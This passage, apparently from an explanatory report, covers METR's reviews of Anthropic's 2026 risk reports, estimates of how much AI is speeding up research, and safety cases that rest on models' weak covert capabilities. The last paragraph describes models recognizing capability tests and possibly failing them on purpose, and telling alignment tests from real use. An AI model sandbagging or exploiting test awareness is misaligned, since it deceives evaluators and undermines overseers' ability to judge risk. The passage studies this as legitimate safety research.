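Other evidence supports a smaller uplift. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. His estimate is a minimum for an earlier period, so it's compatible with Cotra's but doesn't confirm it.

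The study doesn't use human completion times, but it still depends on benchmarks. If Anthropic trained its models more heavily on the kinds of task in AECI, the index would rise faster than the models' usefulness. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. METR's capability index, MCI, hadn't started rising faster at the beginning of 2026, which is another reason for caution about the size of the speed-up.

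Outsiders can't resolve the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator, using figures in the private version of the report.

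The study is the best evidence so far about which errors matter more for AI research. It suggests that benchmark-based forecasts have put the start of a large speed-up too late, even though they leave out judgment. It can't show how long the speed-up will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop it, but a shortage of judgment might not show until people had handed nearly all other work to AI.

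### Safety claims that depend on weak models

Companies also use limits on capability to argue that their current models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case against dangerous misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Its other claims concern the models' motives and the safeguards around them.

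In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

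An argument of this kind stops holding as models improve. Suppose a model counts as safe because its time horizon is a quarter of what some form of sabotage would require. At 3.6 months per doubling, newer models would close that gap in about seven months. If the true time horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, as ErnestScribbler's calculation allows, the gap may close in less than three months. METR published its review in October, about three months after the date the risk assessment covered.

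The direction of an error in the yardstick therefore matters. If it makes models look too capable, companies may add safeguards earlier than necessary, but if it makes them look too weak, the argument for safety may already have failed when the company publishes it. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how narrow the margin can be. The reviewers judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

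When benchmarks can no longer measure the best models, companies need other evidence of what the models can't do. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey of people who worked with its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The review also found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

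A model that recognized a capability test could also, in principle, fail it on purpose. Its measured time horizon would then be too short, and timing human workers could not show by how much. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake.
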